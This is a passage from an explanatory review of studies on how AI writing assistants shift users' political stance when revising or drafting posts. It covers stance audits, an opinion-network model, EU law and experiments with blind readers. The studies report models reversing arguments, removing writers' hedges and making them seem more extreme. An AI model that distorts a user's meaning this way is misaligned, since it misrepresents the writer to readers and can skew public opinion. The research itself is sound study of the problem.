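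Part of the disagreement comes from what each team compared. Sourati and colleagues asked whether a revision stayed close to its draft. Abdulhai and colleagues asked whether it moved further than the writer's own revision, and in the same direction as other people's texts. Both can be true, because a thousand drafts can each stay close to the original even if they all shift slightly in the same direction.

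It is also hard to say what counts as close. The same grammar edits by GPT-5 mini, for instance, scored 0.051 with one embedding model and 0.013 with another. A similarity of 0.95 needs a baseline, such as the score for two students' essays on the same topic, or for an essay and a copy with its conclusion reversed.

The texts and instructions also differed. A story usually has no position to reverse, while the meaning of an argument can depend on one "not" or on the order of two nouns. In one sample from Sourati and colleagues, a character is strapped to a chair, and the "academic" rewrite mentions "limited torsional mobility". The phrase is absurd in fiction, but it doesn't change what happens in the story.

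Several of Sourati and colleagues' instructions also told the model to preserve the meaning. Abdulhai and colleagues supplied comments that called for changes of substance, and two of their five instructions asked for new material. When they removed the comments and asked only for grammar corrections, the shifts became small. Both conclusions can be true because the studies measured change differently, and the difference in tasks probably explains much of the gap between the sizes of the shifts they found. The studies also used different models, all weaker than those people use now, so the exact figures may not apply to current models.

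When someone uses a model to revise a post or a complaint, the most likely result is that most of the content survives but a few claims don't. Embeddings are poorly suited to finding those claims. The sentence about perks and cons, for example, would probably get a high similarity score because every idea in it is still there. A better method would be to list the claims in each draft and have people check which ones the model kept, strengthened, dropped or invented. None of these three teams did this on a large scale. Researchers have gone further with one part of meaning, by scoring which side of a political question a text takes before and after a model revises it.

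## Tests for political drift, and a model of how it could spread

Tsirtsis and colleagues had nine language models rewrite people's texts on contested topics. The models shifted the texts' stance in fairly consistent directions, even when told to keep the writer's meaning. The team then built a mathematical model of how opinion in a social network might change if many people used such a tool.

### How the audit worked

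The original texts came from two public collections of texts labelled by stance. One contains tweets from 2016 about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. The other contains single sentences from the web for or against abortion, cloning, the death penalty, gun control, marijuana legalisation, the minimum wage, nuclear energy or school uniforms. Abortion is in both, so there are 13 topics in total.

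The researchers had models improve the tweets, which is revision, and turn the single-sentence arguments into posts, which is closer to drafting because the model has to supply more of the text. Summaries of the work tend to merge the two tasks. For example, the University of Oxford's press release *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026) describes models rewriting people's posts and lists gun control, marijuana legalisation and the death penalty among the affected topics. But the team tested those three topics only with the single-sentence arguments.

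The nine models came from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families. Eight are open-weight, which means anyone can download them, and have 8 to 70 billion parameters. The ninth, GPT-5.6 Luna, is proprietary. Each model had a standing instruction to make posts clear and concise "while keeping the user's voice and meaning", and to write two or three sentences. The team then asked it to improve the tweet, make it more engaging or write a more polished version. They ran each of these three requests five times, so every tweet had 15 revisions per model.

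To score stance, the researchers used embeddings, the lists of numbers that place similar texts close together. For each topic, they averaged the embeddings of the human texts in favour and, separately, of those against. They then scored any other text by how close it lay to each average:

score = exp(s₁/T) / (exp(s₁/T) + exp(s₀/T))

Here s₁ is the text's similarity to the "in favour" average, s₀ is its similarity to the "against" average, and T is a constant that sets how sharply the score changes with the difference between s₁ and s₀. A score of 0 means against, 1 means in favour, and 0.5 means the text is equally close to both. The team built five such classifiers per topic, each with a different embedding model, and averaged their scores, giving more weight to the more accurate classifiers.

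The bias of a revision is its score minus the score of the original:

β = y − x

For example, one feminist tweet complaining that trying to improve the world apparently "makes me ugly" scored 0.704. A Llama model's version, in which the writer is proud and "unapologetically beautiful", scored 0.965, so the bias was +0.261.

For each topic, the team used equal numbers of tweets for and against, up to 200 of each, and only tweets that the classifiers had placed on the correct side. They excluded revisions that switched sides from the main analysis, because a writer would be unlikely to publish them. The analysis therefore measures drift within a side, such as mild support becoming strong or firm opposition becoming weak.

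### Which way the posts moved

Gemma 3 12B, the paper's main example, moved tweets towards "in favour" on five of the six Twitter topics and towards "against" on the sixth, atheism. The other models followed broadly the same pattern, although a few combinations of model and topic showed no clear bias. Among the topics tested with single-sentence arguments, the models moved texts in favour of gun control and marijuana legalisation and against the death penalty, according to Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026), in *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*.

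Many of these shifts are in a liberal direction, but Gemma 3 12B moved tweets in favour of both Clinton and Trump. Unlike a partisan lean, a general preference for positive wording could explain this, because it would soften attacks on either candidate and strengthen praise for both.

Positive wording might also explain the result for atheism. In this collection, many tweets "against" atheism are simply religious, and a model that makes a Bible verse more uplifting also makes it sound more devout. Atheist tweets are often jibes at religion, so a model that removes the jibe can remove the atheism with it. One tweet said that Jesus "wasn't real", and Gemma's version began "Jesus' story continues to inspire and challenge us today". The shift towards gun control is harder to explain this way, since people can argue for gun rights just as positively.

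The researchers also compared the biases with the models' stated opinions. They prompted each model to write a statement about the topic, starting with "I believe that", and scored it with the same classifiers. Across combinations of model and topic, the correlation between stated opinion and bias was 0.41, so differences in stated opinion account for only about a sixth of the variation in bias. On atheism, the models' statements were favorable, but their revisions pushed tweets against it. A model's stated opinions are therefore a poor predictor of how it will change other people's posts.

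An appendix reports how often a revision took the opposite side from the original. For tweets on the Twitter topics that began on each side, the table shows the percentage of revisions by Gemma 3 12B and GPT-5.6 Luna that switched sides.

| Topic | Gemma: for → against | Gemma: against → for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for → against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against → for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4 | 60.8 | 0.9 | 18.8 |
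| Acknowledging climate change | 6.4 | 56.7 | 0.6 | 14.9 |
| Abortion | 1.7 | 16.6 | 0.9 | 5.6 |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.7 | 11.7 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Donald Trump | 7.9 | 7.7 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Atheism | 19.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3.6 |

Some of these reversals are clearly real. One tweet mocked alarm about melting ice with the hashtag #climatechangehoax. A Ministral model treated the sarcasm as literal and returned a warning that ended in #ClimateAction. Another tweet cheered someone on with the hashtag #AbortionIsMurder, and a Llama model's version ended in #ProChoice. Most writers would notice these changes unless they posted the result without reading it.

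### Whether the scores measure stance

A text's score on the scale from "against" to "in favour" is the classifier's confidence that the text is in favour, not a measure of how strongly it is in favour. A cheerful feminist slogan gets a higher score than a bitter, ironic feminist tweet because it is easier to classify, even though the tweet may come from a more committed feminist.

In one of the paper's own examples, the score moved a long way against atheism, although neither version of the message takes a position on it. The writer joked about repeatedly being asked whether they were going to be a vicar and being "scared it might actually happen". In Gemma's revision, the writer is "half-convinced it's my destiny" and asks for prayers. The score fell from 0.231 to 0.061, but the main change was in the writer's attitude to becoming a vicar.

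However, explicitness alone can't explain the main result, a consistent shift in one direction. If models only made every post more explicit, tweets in favour would score higher and tweets against would score lower, and with equal numbers of each, the changes would roughly cancel. The cause must affect the two sides differently. It could be a real shift in stance, or classifiers that misread a positive tone as support.

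Tsirtsis and colleagues checked the measure by telling Gemma 3 12B to hold views ranging from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. As expected, the bias rose for Clinton and fell for Trump as the instruction became more liberal, and the bias in favour of abortion weakened and even reversed under conservative instructions. The scores therefore respond to political stance, but this check doesn't show how much of the bias under the neutral instruction comes from tone.

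The classifiers correctly labelled 87% of the human-written tweets overall, but only 82% of those on feminism, the topic with the highest rate of reversals for most models. The revisions differ in style from human writing, and the researchers didn't check the revisions' scores against human judgements, though they recommend involving human participants in future work. Having people rate the original and revised tweets without knowing which was which would settle much of the doubt about the scores.

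The audit's texts and models also limit what it can show about current use. The tweets are ten years old, short and often sarcastic, and they contain references that a model may not understand. People who ask for help with a post may write longer and plainer drafts. The instruction to write two or three sentences probably made models add material to one-line tweets.

Most of the models are much smaller than those behind the leading chatbots. GPT-5.6 Luna had a lower rate of reversal than Gemma 3 12B in ten of the table's twelve comparisons, and in the other two both rates were below 4%. But larger models didn't always have lower rates of reversal. For tweets against feminism, Llama's rate fell from 52% with 8 billion parameters to 42% with 70 billion, while Qwen's rose from 30% with 8 billion to 36% with 32 billion. Luna's rate was still nearly a fifth for revisions of tweets against feminism,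 and about a fifth for posts it wrote from arguments against gun control.

As of early December 2026, no independent team appears to have replicated the audit or published a reply to it. The nearest independent evidence comes from Sourati and colleagues, whose software attributed congressional speeches to Democrats more often after language models had rewritten them.

### From single posts to a network

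The audit covers one revision at a time. To study what many revisions might do, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a 1990 opinion model by the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen. Other researchers have tested the original model against small-group experiments and real cases, including book clubs and the negotiations for the 2015 Paris climate agreement.

Each person in the model has an opinion between 0 and 1, and begins with a fixed starting opinion that never loses all its influence. In every round, people see what their contacts appear to think and form a new opinion by averaging that with their own starting opinion. The AI's effect comes in between, because contacts publish revised posts. The update rule is:

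xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ yⱼ(t)

- xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion in round t, and xᵢ(0) is their starting opinion.
- λᵢ is their stubbornness, the weight they give to their starting opinion.
- Wᵢⱼ is the share of i's attention that goes to person j. Each person's shares add up to 1.
- yⱼ(t) is the opinion that j appears to hold after the AI has revised j's post.

Without the AI, yⱼ would equal xⱼ and this would be the original model. For their mathematical results, the researchers assumed that the AI moves every opinion part of the way towards a fixed neutral point:

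y = m x + (1 − m) ν

The neutral point ν is the one opinion that revision leaves unchanged. The number m, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the writer's own position that remains after revision. If m is 0.8, the revision moves each post a fifth of the way to ν. The researchers compare the effect to an "invisible neighbor" who talks to everyone and never changes their mind.

This straight-line rule fits some of the audit's results better than others. It can turn mild support into strong support only if the neutral point is near 1, and it never makes posts on both sides more extreme. The researchers instead used curves fitted to the audit data in their simulations.

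### How the network amplifies a small bias

The one-off bias is how much a single round of revision would change the average post if everyone expressed their starting opinion. If that average opinion is a, then:

B = (1 − m)(ν − a)

The long-run shift has a simple formula if everyone is equally stubborn and everyone receives as much attention in total as they give. Under those conditions, people's opinions without the AI would still average a in the long run. Call the AI's eventual effect on the average s. The average post then differs from a by m × s, the part of the shift that survives revision, plus the one-off bias B. People give posts a weight of 1 − λ, and the average stops moving when:

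s = (1 − λ)(m s + B)

Solving for s gives the amplification factor:

s = B × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

The bias grows because people who read revised posts move a little and then write new posts from their new positions, which the AI also revises. The process levels off because everyone's starting opinion keeps pulling them back. The factor is greater than 1 only when m(1 − λ) exceeds λ, so a sufficiently stubborn population ends up with a shift smaller than the one-off bias.

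Suppose the average person leans slightly against a proposal, at 0.45. The AI's neutral point is 0.7, m is 0.8, and stubbornness is 0.3. The one-off bias is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The amplification factor is 0.7 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 1.59. The long-run shift is therefore about 0.08, which moves the average to 0.53, slightly in favor of the proposal.

| Round | Average opinion in revised posts | Average opinion people then hold |
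|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.450 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.485 |
| 2 | 0.528 | 0.505 |
| 3 | 0.544 | 0.516 |
| 10 | 0.563 | 0.529 |
| Long run | 0.564 | 0.530 |

Most of the movement happens in the first few rounds, and the average passes the midpoint in the second round. The posts also stay more favourable to the proposal than the people who write them, so anyone judging public opinion from the network would overestimate support.

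The result depends heavily on stubbornness. If λ is 0.6 instead of 0.3, the factor falls to about 0.59 and the average reaches only 0.48, which is still against the proposal. The number of users also matters. If 60% of people use the tool and they are spread evenly through the network, the average ends at about 0.505, barely past the midpoint.

The final shift can be small even when the amplification factor is large. Suppose that, in the original example, the AI moves posts only a twentieth of the way to its neutral point, so that m is 0.95. The factor rises to about 2.1, but it multiplies a one-off bias of only 0.0125, so the final shift is less than 0.03.

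### Simulations on the Twitter network

The researchers then ran the model on real networks, mainly a sample of Twitter with about 81,000 users and 1.8 million follower connections. Simulations on Facebook and Google Plus networks gave similar results. The researchers assigned users' opinions and stubbornness at random. In the main setting, 40% of users began with opinions around 0.75 and the rest around 0.25. The average opinion was therefore 0.45 and the average stubbornness was 0.3, both as in the worked example.

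In each simulation, a chosen fraction of users had Gemma 3 12B revise everything they posted. For each topic, a curve fitted to the audit data determined how far each post moved. The team ran each simulation for 100 rounds and repeated it with 20 sets of random draws.

Average opinion stayed against abortion when nobody used the AI, and became more favourable as more people used it. Across topics, the long-run average moved further where the audit had found a larger bias. The shift was greatest when the population was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side.

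In the most extreme case on the topic of abortion, the shift was 8.9 times the one-off bias. That figure probably comes from a population with very little stubbornness. In the straight-line version of the model, the amplification factor can't exceed (1 − λ)/λ, which is about 2.3 when λ is 0.3. A factor of 8.9 would require a λ of about 0.1, which means people give 90% of the weight to what others appear to think. The fitted curves aren't straight lines, so this limit is only a rough guide to the simulations.

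The simulations also assume that AI users have every post revised and accept every result. In an appendix, the researchers let people use the AI less as their opinions moved away from the middle. They report that the stronger this tendency was, the further the average opinion shifted towards the AI's bias. This is unexpected, since fewer revised posts should carry less bias into the network, and the paper doesn't explain it.

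Readers in the model take every post at face value. They don't discount text that looks polished or AI-written, and they don't give more weight to a friend whose real opinion they already know. If they did, the revised posts would influence them less. The model also leaves out news, events and the ranking of posts in a feed, and its rounds don't correspond to any set length of time, such as a day or a year.

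The model also assumes that the audit's curves, which describe changes in classifier scores, match changes in the opinion that human readers perceive. If a revision raises a classifier's confidence from 0.70 to 0.97 but readers perceive about the same opinion in both versions, the simulation overstates the effect.

Nobody has shown that a real population's opinions move in this way. Tsirtsis and colleagues measured the output of models but simulated the people, and they write that a large study of users on a real platform is still needed. The title of Wachter and colleagues' summary, which says AI "can subtly manipulate opinion at scale", is therefore stronger than the evidence. The work does show that a small, consistent bias could matter more than its size suggests if people are easily influenced and many use the same tool.

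A platform could also change the direction of such a bias. The researchers found that X's tool for explaining other people's posts leaned pro-life because of a single line in the company's instructions to its model.

### What European law requires

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that European Union law allows a tool to shift users' posts in this way. They consider the AI Act, which regulates AI systems and models, and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Their overall conclusion still looks right, but parts of the analysis are out of date, and the rules on marking AI text cover more revision than the paper suggests.

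The AI Act is already in force, contrary to the paper's description. It entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

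Those duties may not cover political drift in revisions. Developers must document how they test their models, but Tsirtsis and colleagues find it unclear whether they must test for such drift. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", but the researchers doubt that a biased revision would qualify, because the Act's examples are more serious harms such as large-scale disinformation.

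The Act has stricter rules for systems intended to influence elections or how people vote. A button for improving posts has no such purpose, so the researchers conclude that these rules don't apply. Stand-alone systems that do qualify won't have to comply until 2 December 2027, because the European Parliament (2026) voted in June to postpone the duties. The postponement took effect on 27 July, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reported.

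The Digital Services Act is more relevant. It requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to civic discourse and elections. Stance drift could count as such a risk, but Tsirtsis and colleagues think a court would want evidence that it affects people's opinions or votes, and such evidence doesn't yet exist. They also doubt that the EU will enforce the law firmly against large American companies, although one of the reports they cite is about a €120 million fine on X for breaking it.

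The AI Act's transparency rules are more directly relevant to revision, but the paper mentions the main one only in a footnote. Article 50(2) requires developers to put a machine-readable mark on text their systems generate or alter. It has applied since 2 August 2026, and Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for systems already on the market.

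The European Commission's July guidelines (2026) exempt from marking spelling and grammar corrections and light polishing that leaves the substance, meaning and style alone. Rewriting that changes "style, structure and meaning" beyond such corrections must carry a mark. By that standard, many of the revisions in the audit would need one. But a tool can't easily detect when its changes require a mark, since a request for polishing can produce a reversed argument. Developers may therefore be safest marking everything.

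Article 50(4) also requires a visible label on some published text on matters of public interest. Tsirtsis and colleagues give news agencies as an example of who must use it, but the duty is broader under the guidelines, which cover text that conveys opinions as well as facts. Their examples include a weather service's social media post and a listed company's reports. A campaign group that has a model rewrite its statement on gun control could therefore need a label.

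The group could avoid the label if someone took editorial responsibility and a person with relevant knowledge checked the substance, including the facts. A quick read for grammar isn't enough. The group would also lose the exemption if a model made substantive changes after that person had signed off, which could easily happen if someone ran an approved statement through a chatbot one last time.

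Private individuals don't have to label their posts, because the Act's definition of a deployer (the person or body using an AI system) excludes personal, non-professional use. Their revised posts may still carry the machine-readable mark, which a platform could detect and show to readers. But the mark records only that AI generated or altered the text, so readers couldn't tell whether the writer's draft had been milder or had taken the other side.

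## A large experiment with writers and blind readers

In the audit by Tsirtsis and colleagues, classifiers scored the revised posts, so the results can't show how people would see them. Röttger and colleagues used human readers to test for perceptual distortion, a systematic difference in how readers see the same writer with and without AI help. The readers were blind, meaning nobody told them AI was involved.

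The work consists of five studies with 2,939 writers and almost 20,000 readers, all adults in the UK. The researchers registered their plans for each study in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results.

| Study | Dates | Participants | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | June–July 2025 | 1,501 writers, 10,017 readers | Measure how AI help changes readers' impressions |
| Warnings | November–December 2025 | 669 writers | Test whether warned writers edit more or choose differently |
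| Remedies | December 2025–January 2026 | 769 writers, 2,543 readers | Try to make the AI keep the writer's position |
| Trust | June 2026 | 802 readers | Measure trust in writers with real money |
| Persuasion | June 2026 | 7,996 readers | Measure changes in readers' own opinions |

### How the main study worked

Each writer received three political propositions, drawn at random from a pool of 100. One proposition in the pool was that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory for everyone eligible. The researchers based the pool on issues that people had raised in real conversations with chatbots, and balanced left-wing propositions with right-wing ones.

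For each of three propositions, writers gave the 0–100 rating, at least two bullet points and a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o then worked from one of these inputs. Across the three propositions, each writer had each model once and each type of input was used once.

Models that had only the rating or the bullet points were drafting, with instructions to write 100–150 words. Those that had the writer's paragraph were revising, because they were told either to "improve" or to "rewrite" it without changing its length. Only a third of the AI paragraphs were revisions, and the study's headline figures combine them with the drafts.

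The writers then edited the AI paragraph until they felt it reflected their opinion. Finally, they chose either that version or their own paragraph to explain their view to someone.

Each reader rated ten paragraphs on 29 attributes, which covered the writing, the opinion, and the writer's personality, emotions and background. About ten readers rated each paragraph. For the 20 attributes with a 0–100 scale, the researchers estimated the difference in average rating between AI-assisted and human paragraphs. The AI-assisted paragraphs included the writers' edits, so the differences reflect the distortion that remained after writers had a chance to correct it.

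### Clearer, more extreme and less angry

Paragraphs written with AI help scored 23.4 points higher for informativeness and 9.5 points higher for clarity. Readers rated their writers as 7.8 points more confident, 4.5 points more extreme and 3.7 points less angry.

Extremeness is the distance between 50 and the position that readers attribute to the writer. If readers would place a writer at 65 based on the writer's own paragraph, they would typically place the same writer at about 69 or 70 based on an AI-assisted one. They would move a writer at 35 to about 30 or 31.

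The gain in informativeness is by far the largest. Writers had to comment on assigned topics, while a model can supply arguments and facts about almost anything. But readers rated how informative a paragraph seemed, which doesn't show whether its facts were right.

Readers also thought the AI-assisted writers were better educated, richer and more likely to be white. Sourati and colleagues had found that software made more mistakes about writers' age and gender after AI rewriting, and these results show that human readers form skewed impressions too. Röttger and colleagues point out that younger and better-educated people in rich countries already use AI more. If AI also makes its users look more capable to employers or universities, it could widen existing gaps.

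Writers came across as more extreme but less angry, even though extreme views and hostility usually go together in politics. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, found the same combination on Reddit's largest political forum. After ChatGPT's release, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' more conservative, while comments in general became less toxic and hostile.

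The Reddit evidence is less direct, because the researchers had to infer AI use from signs such as a comment's length. They measured political leaning by comparing a comment's phrases with those used in Congress, so a model that replaces everyday words with formal political vocabulary might raise the score without changing the position. The mechanism is probably also different, because comments that looked AI-assisted tended to echo the post they were answering, whereas the writers in the British experiment weren't answering anyone.

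Röttger and colleagues compared readers' ratings with the British writers' own answers to the same questions and found that AI help made readers less accurate overall. The AI's effect on readers' impressions therefore can't be explained entirely by its expressing the writers' views better than they could, though that may be the right explanation for some writers. A muddled paragraph can make a firm opinion look moderate, and a clearer version would correct that impression.

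Training on human ratings could explain some of the added confidence. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that people checking AI answers missed more errors when the answers sounded assertive. Reward models seem to learn a similar bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that every reward model tested preferred a blunt wrong answer to a wrong answer that expressed uncertainty. When correct answers expressed uncertainty, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

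Training a language model to score well on such a reward model can teach it to drop "I think" and "probably". That evidence comes from questions with right and wrong answers, where an unnecessary hedge does little harm, but in a political paragraph the hedge is often part of the writer's opinion.

### Revision distorted less than drafting

The average distortion across the attributes was 6.0 points when the model was asked to "improve" the writer's paragraph and 4.8 points when it was asked to "rewrite" it. The average was about 10 points when the model drafted from a rating or from bullet points, so revision distorted readers' impressions roughly half as much as drafting did.

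The bullet points helped surprisingly little. They gave the model the writer's reasons, yet the distortion was about as large as when the model had only a number. Much of what readers infer about a writer must come from things that bullet points leave out, such as hedges, asides, and how much space each reason gets. The model can keep some of these when it is given a full paragraph.

The pooled figures probably overstate the effects of revision. Each kind of input was used equally often, so the average distortion across all AI paragraphs was around 8.5 points, compared with about 5.4 for revisions. If every effect shrank in proportion, a revision would make its writer seem about 3 points more extreme, rather than the pooled 4.5. This is a rough estimate, since some effects may shrink more than others.

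The small difference between "improve" and "rewrite" makes sense, because asking a model to improve a text encourages it to make the text more impressive, while it can rewrite a text just by changing the words. Both instructions also fixed the length, which people seldom do. Huber and Niklaus found that models tend to pad very short texts, so everyday revision of a short post could distort it more than these figures suggest. Asking the model to correct only the grammar would probably distort the text less.

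Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, looked more closely at drafting from a bare position. They had a model argue for one of five positions, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", on 112 debate topics. A second run of the same model then read the argument and picked the position it expressed. With GPT-5.4, the second run picked the assigned position at least 98% of the time when that position was a strong one, but only 15% of the time when it was "agree" and 14% when it was "disagree".

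Across the models tested, one of the main changes was from a moderate position to the strong one on the same side. Someone who mildly supports a higher fuel tax usually has reasons for holding back, such as the cost to rural drivers. The word "agree" doesn't include those reasons, so the model writes only the case in favour. Some of the change may instead come from how the model reads the argument, and a small comparison with human readers on one proposition suggested that both the writing and the reading contribute.

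### Writers seldom edited, and warnings made no difference

The researchers asked writers to edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but the writers changed only 23% of the paragraphs. They preferred 63% of the AI paragraphs to their own.

The same writers were happiest for AI to make their text seem clearer and more relevant, and it did. It also made them seem more extreme and less open to changing their minds, which were the effects they were least happy for it to have.

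Writers might have accepted the unwelcome changes because they didn't know about them. Röttger and colleagues tested this with a new group of writers. Some saw a pop-up warning about the two welcome changes, some about the two unwelcome ones, and some about all four. The rest saw no warning. Those who were warned had to acknowledge the warning before editing the AI paragraph and again before choosing between the two versions. None of the warnings changed how often writers edited or preferred the AI paragraph.

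A general warning doesn't identify which sentence to check, so to act on it, writers would have to compare the two paragraphs and notice, for example, that "probably" had been removed. A tool that marks every change, as LinkedIn's new proofreader does, might work better, but this study didn't test one.

Feeling in control may also make writers less careful. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) found that people who wrote with AI suggestions felt fully in control because they could always edit the text, yet didn't notice how the AI was influencing them.

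Warnings have also failed to stop autocomplete from changing writers' opinions. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues, some of them with deliberately biased autocomplete suggestions. In a survey afterwards, those who had the suggestions had moved towards the position the suggestions favoured. According to Scientific American, this happened whether people were warned before or after they wrote. Autocomplete makes suggestions while someone is still working out what to say, so it could change opinions more easily than a revision of a finished draft.

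Alternatively, writers may have understood the warning and disliked looking more extreme, but accepted it for the sake of a much clearer paragraph. People often reward qualities in AI text that they weren't asked to judge. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites several studies in which raters, or models trained to imitate them, favoured answers that were longer, more assertive or more agreeable.

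The stakes were also low, since the writers were paid participants and nobody they knew would read the result. Röttger and colleagues accept that people might check and edit more carefully when their job or reputation depends on the text.

### Two attempts to keep the writer's position

The remedies study tested ways to reduce the increase in extremeness. The models worked only from bullet points because the main study had found the largest increase there, so the results apply to drafting. Without a remedy, the AI paragraphs made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme.

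The first remedy added 113 words to the model's instructions, stating that AI help makes writers seem more extreme, that most writers dislike this, and that the model should not distort the writer's position. With this addition, the increase was 6.2 points instead of 7.4. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08) and, even if real, would remove only about a sixth of the increase. A similar instruction had failed in the audit by Tsirtsis and colleagues.

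The second remedy, reranking, had the model write several versions and used software to choose one. The researchers first trained two reward models on the readers' ratings from the main study. One predicts from a paragraph where readers will place its writer on the 0–100 scale. The other predicts from a writer's bullet points where readers would place them if they read the writer's own paragraph. The AI then wrote ten candidate paragraphs, and the software calculated a penalty for each:

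d = |p − 50| − |b − 50|

penalty = w × |d|

- p is the predicted position of the candidate paragraph.
- b is the predicted position of the writer's own paragraph.
- d is how much more extreme the candidate looks. It is negative if the candidate looks more moderate.
- w is 0.688 if d is positive and 0.448 otherwise.

The software chose the candidate with the lowest penalty. Suppose b is 70, one candidate scores 74 and another 64. The first is 4 points too extreme, so its penalty is 0.688 × 4, or about 2.75. The second is 6 points too moderate, with a penalty of 0.448 × 6, or about 2.69. The software picks the second, although it is further from the target. The weights reflect the main study, where about 1.5 times as many writers objected to seeming more extreme as objected to seeming more moderate.

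Reranking cut the increase in extremeness by 54.6%, from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers preferred only 48.8% of the reranked paragraphs to their own, compared with 58.9% of the ordinary AI paragraphs.

The method would need some changes before anyone used it for revision. The formula uses only the distance from 50, so a paragraph at 30 gets no penalty when the target is 70, even though it argues the opposite side. A model is unlikely to argue the wrong side when it is given a list of reasons. But models sometimes reverse an argument when revising, so a revision tool would also have to check which side the text argues.

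Revision should be easier in another respect, because a revision tool has the writer's own paragraph and could use the reward model for paragraphs to set the target. That model was wrong by 6.2 points on average, compared with 9.3 points for the reward model that worked from bullet points. The 9.3-point error is larger than the distortion the model was meant to correct. Such errors partly cancel out over hundreds of writers, but they can still give an individual the wrong target.

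### Why the wanted and unwanted changes go together

Reranking used extremeness as its only criterion, but it also weakened changes that writers liked. It reduced the boost to how confident writers seemed by 27.3%, to clarity by 26.9%, and to how knowledgeable they seemed by 16.7%.

The more closely an attribute was linked to extremeness in the readers' ratings, the more reranking reduced the AI's effect on it (a correlation of 0.72 across all the attributes). Readers who thought a writer was extreme also tended to think the writer was confident (a correlation of 0.60), clear (0.52) and, to a lesser degree, knowledgeable (0.28).

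Suppose, for example, that someone writes, "I suppose vaccination should probably be compulsory, though I can see why people would object." A model might turn this into "Vaccination should be compulsory because it protects the most vulnerable." Removing "I suppose", "probably" and the concession makes the sentence clearer, but it also makes the writer sound more confident and the position more extreme. Software that selects a less extreme version will tend to choose one that keeps the hedges, and readers will find that version less clear and its writer less sure.

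Writers who want the clarity and confidence therefore have to accept some of the extremeness, at least with this method. Röttger and colleagues conclude that developers will have little incentive to build more faithful tools unless someone finds a way to avoid this trade-off.

This problem may be avoidable, because clear statements tend to be more extreme but don't have to be. "Vaccination should be compulsory for care workers and for nobody else" is clear, confident and fairly moderate. Reranking can only choose among the versions the model writes, so training a model to write such sentences might work better. Some of the fall in writers' preference may also have come from having the model write the candidates in sets of five.

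### Effects on trust and persuasion

The last two studies tested whether the distortions affect what readers do and think. In the trust study, each reader saw four paragraphs and received 20p with each one. They could keep the money or give any part of it to the paragraph's author. The researchers told them that the author would receive three times the gift and could return some of it. Readers might therefore get back more than they gave, or nothing, so the more they trust the author, the more they should give. In reality, the researchers paid every reader one and a half times what they had given.

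Readers gave 1.56p more to AI-assisted writers than to unassisted ones, about 8% of the 20p.

In the persuasion study, readers rated their agreement with a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. Each reader did this for five propositions, one of which came with an irrelevant text, on a topic such as coral reefs or lighthouses, to measure how much ratings move without an argument. AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further towards the paragraph's position than human paragraphs.

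In both studies, the AI wrote all its paragraphs from bullet points, so the results are evidence about drafting. Revision may have a smaller effect on trust and persuasion, as it did on readers' impressions. The researchers also excluded every case in which the writer had preferred their own paragraph. This is realistic, since people don't usually send a version they like less, but it removes many of the cases where the AI did badly.

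The team measured distortion as the average difference between readers' earlier ratings of the human and AI paragraphs in a pair. From the remaining pairs, it chose the 200 with the most distortion and the 200 with the least.

| | Low distortion | High distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Extra trust in AI-assisted writers | +0.58p | +2.49p |
| Extra persuasion by AI-assisted paragraphs | No significant difference | +2.87 points |

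The low-distortion group had no significant persuasive advantage (p = 0.88), even though the study, with nearly 8,000 readers, was large enough to detect a fairly small effect. So a paragraph isn't more persuasive just because a model wrote it.

Röttger and colleagues conclude that the effects on trust and persuasion result from the change in how readers see the writer. The design can't establish this, because the researchers selected the high-distortion pairs by how much the ratings had changed, rather than assigning distortion at random. They also report that distortion was greater where the writer's own paragraph was weaker.

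The distortion score includes clarity and informativeness, so improving a paragraph's quality raises the score. Two writers could end up with equally good AI paragraphs after starting from very different originals. If the first writer's original was strong, the two versions hardly differ in ratings or persuasiveness. If the second writer's original was rambling, the AI version looks much better on almost every attribute and persuades far more people. The second pair counts as highly distorted, but the gap in persuasion comes from the weak original.

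Both explanations may be partly right. The AI has misled readers if they respond to a false impression of the writer, but if they respond to better arguments, it has helped an inarticulate person make a case, although some of those arguments may be the model's.

The remedies study allows a fairer comparison because it chose at random which paragraphs to rerank. Showing the reranked and ordinary AI paragraphs to new readers would test whether reducing distortion reduces persuasion. The test would not isolate the effect of extremeness, though, because reranking also made the paragraphs less clear.

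The readers in all these studies also did not know that AI had been used. Readers who see a label disclosing its use, or who already know the writer, may react differently.

### More extreme here, more neutral elsewhere

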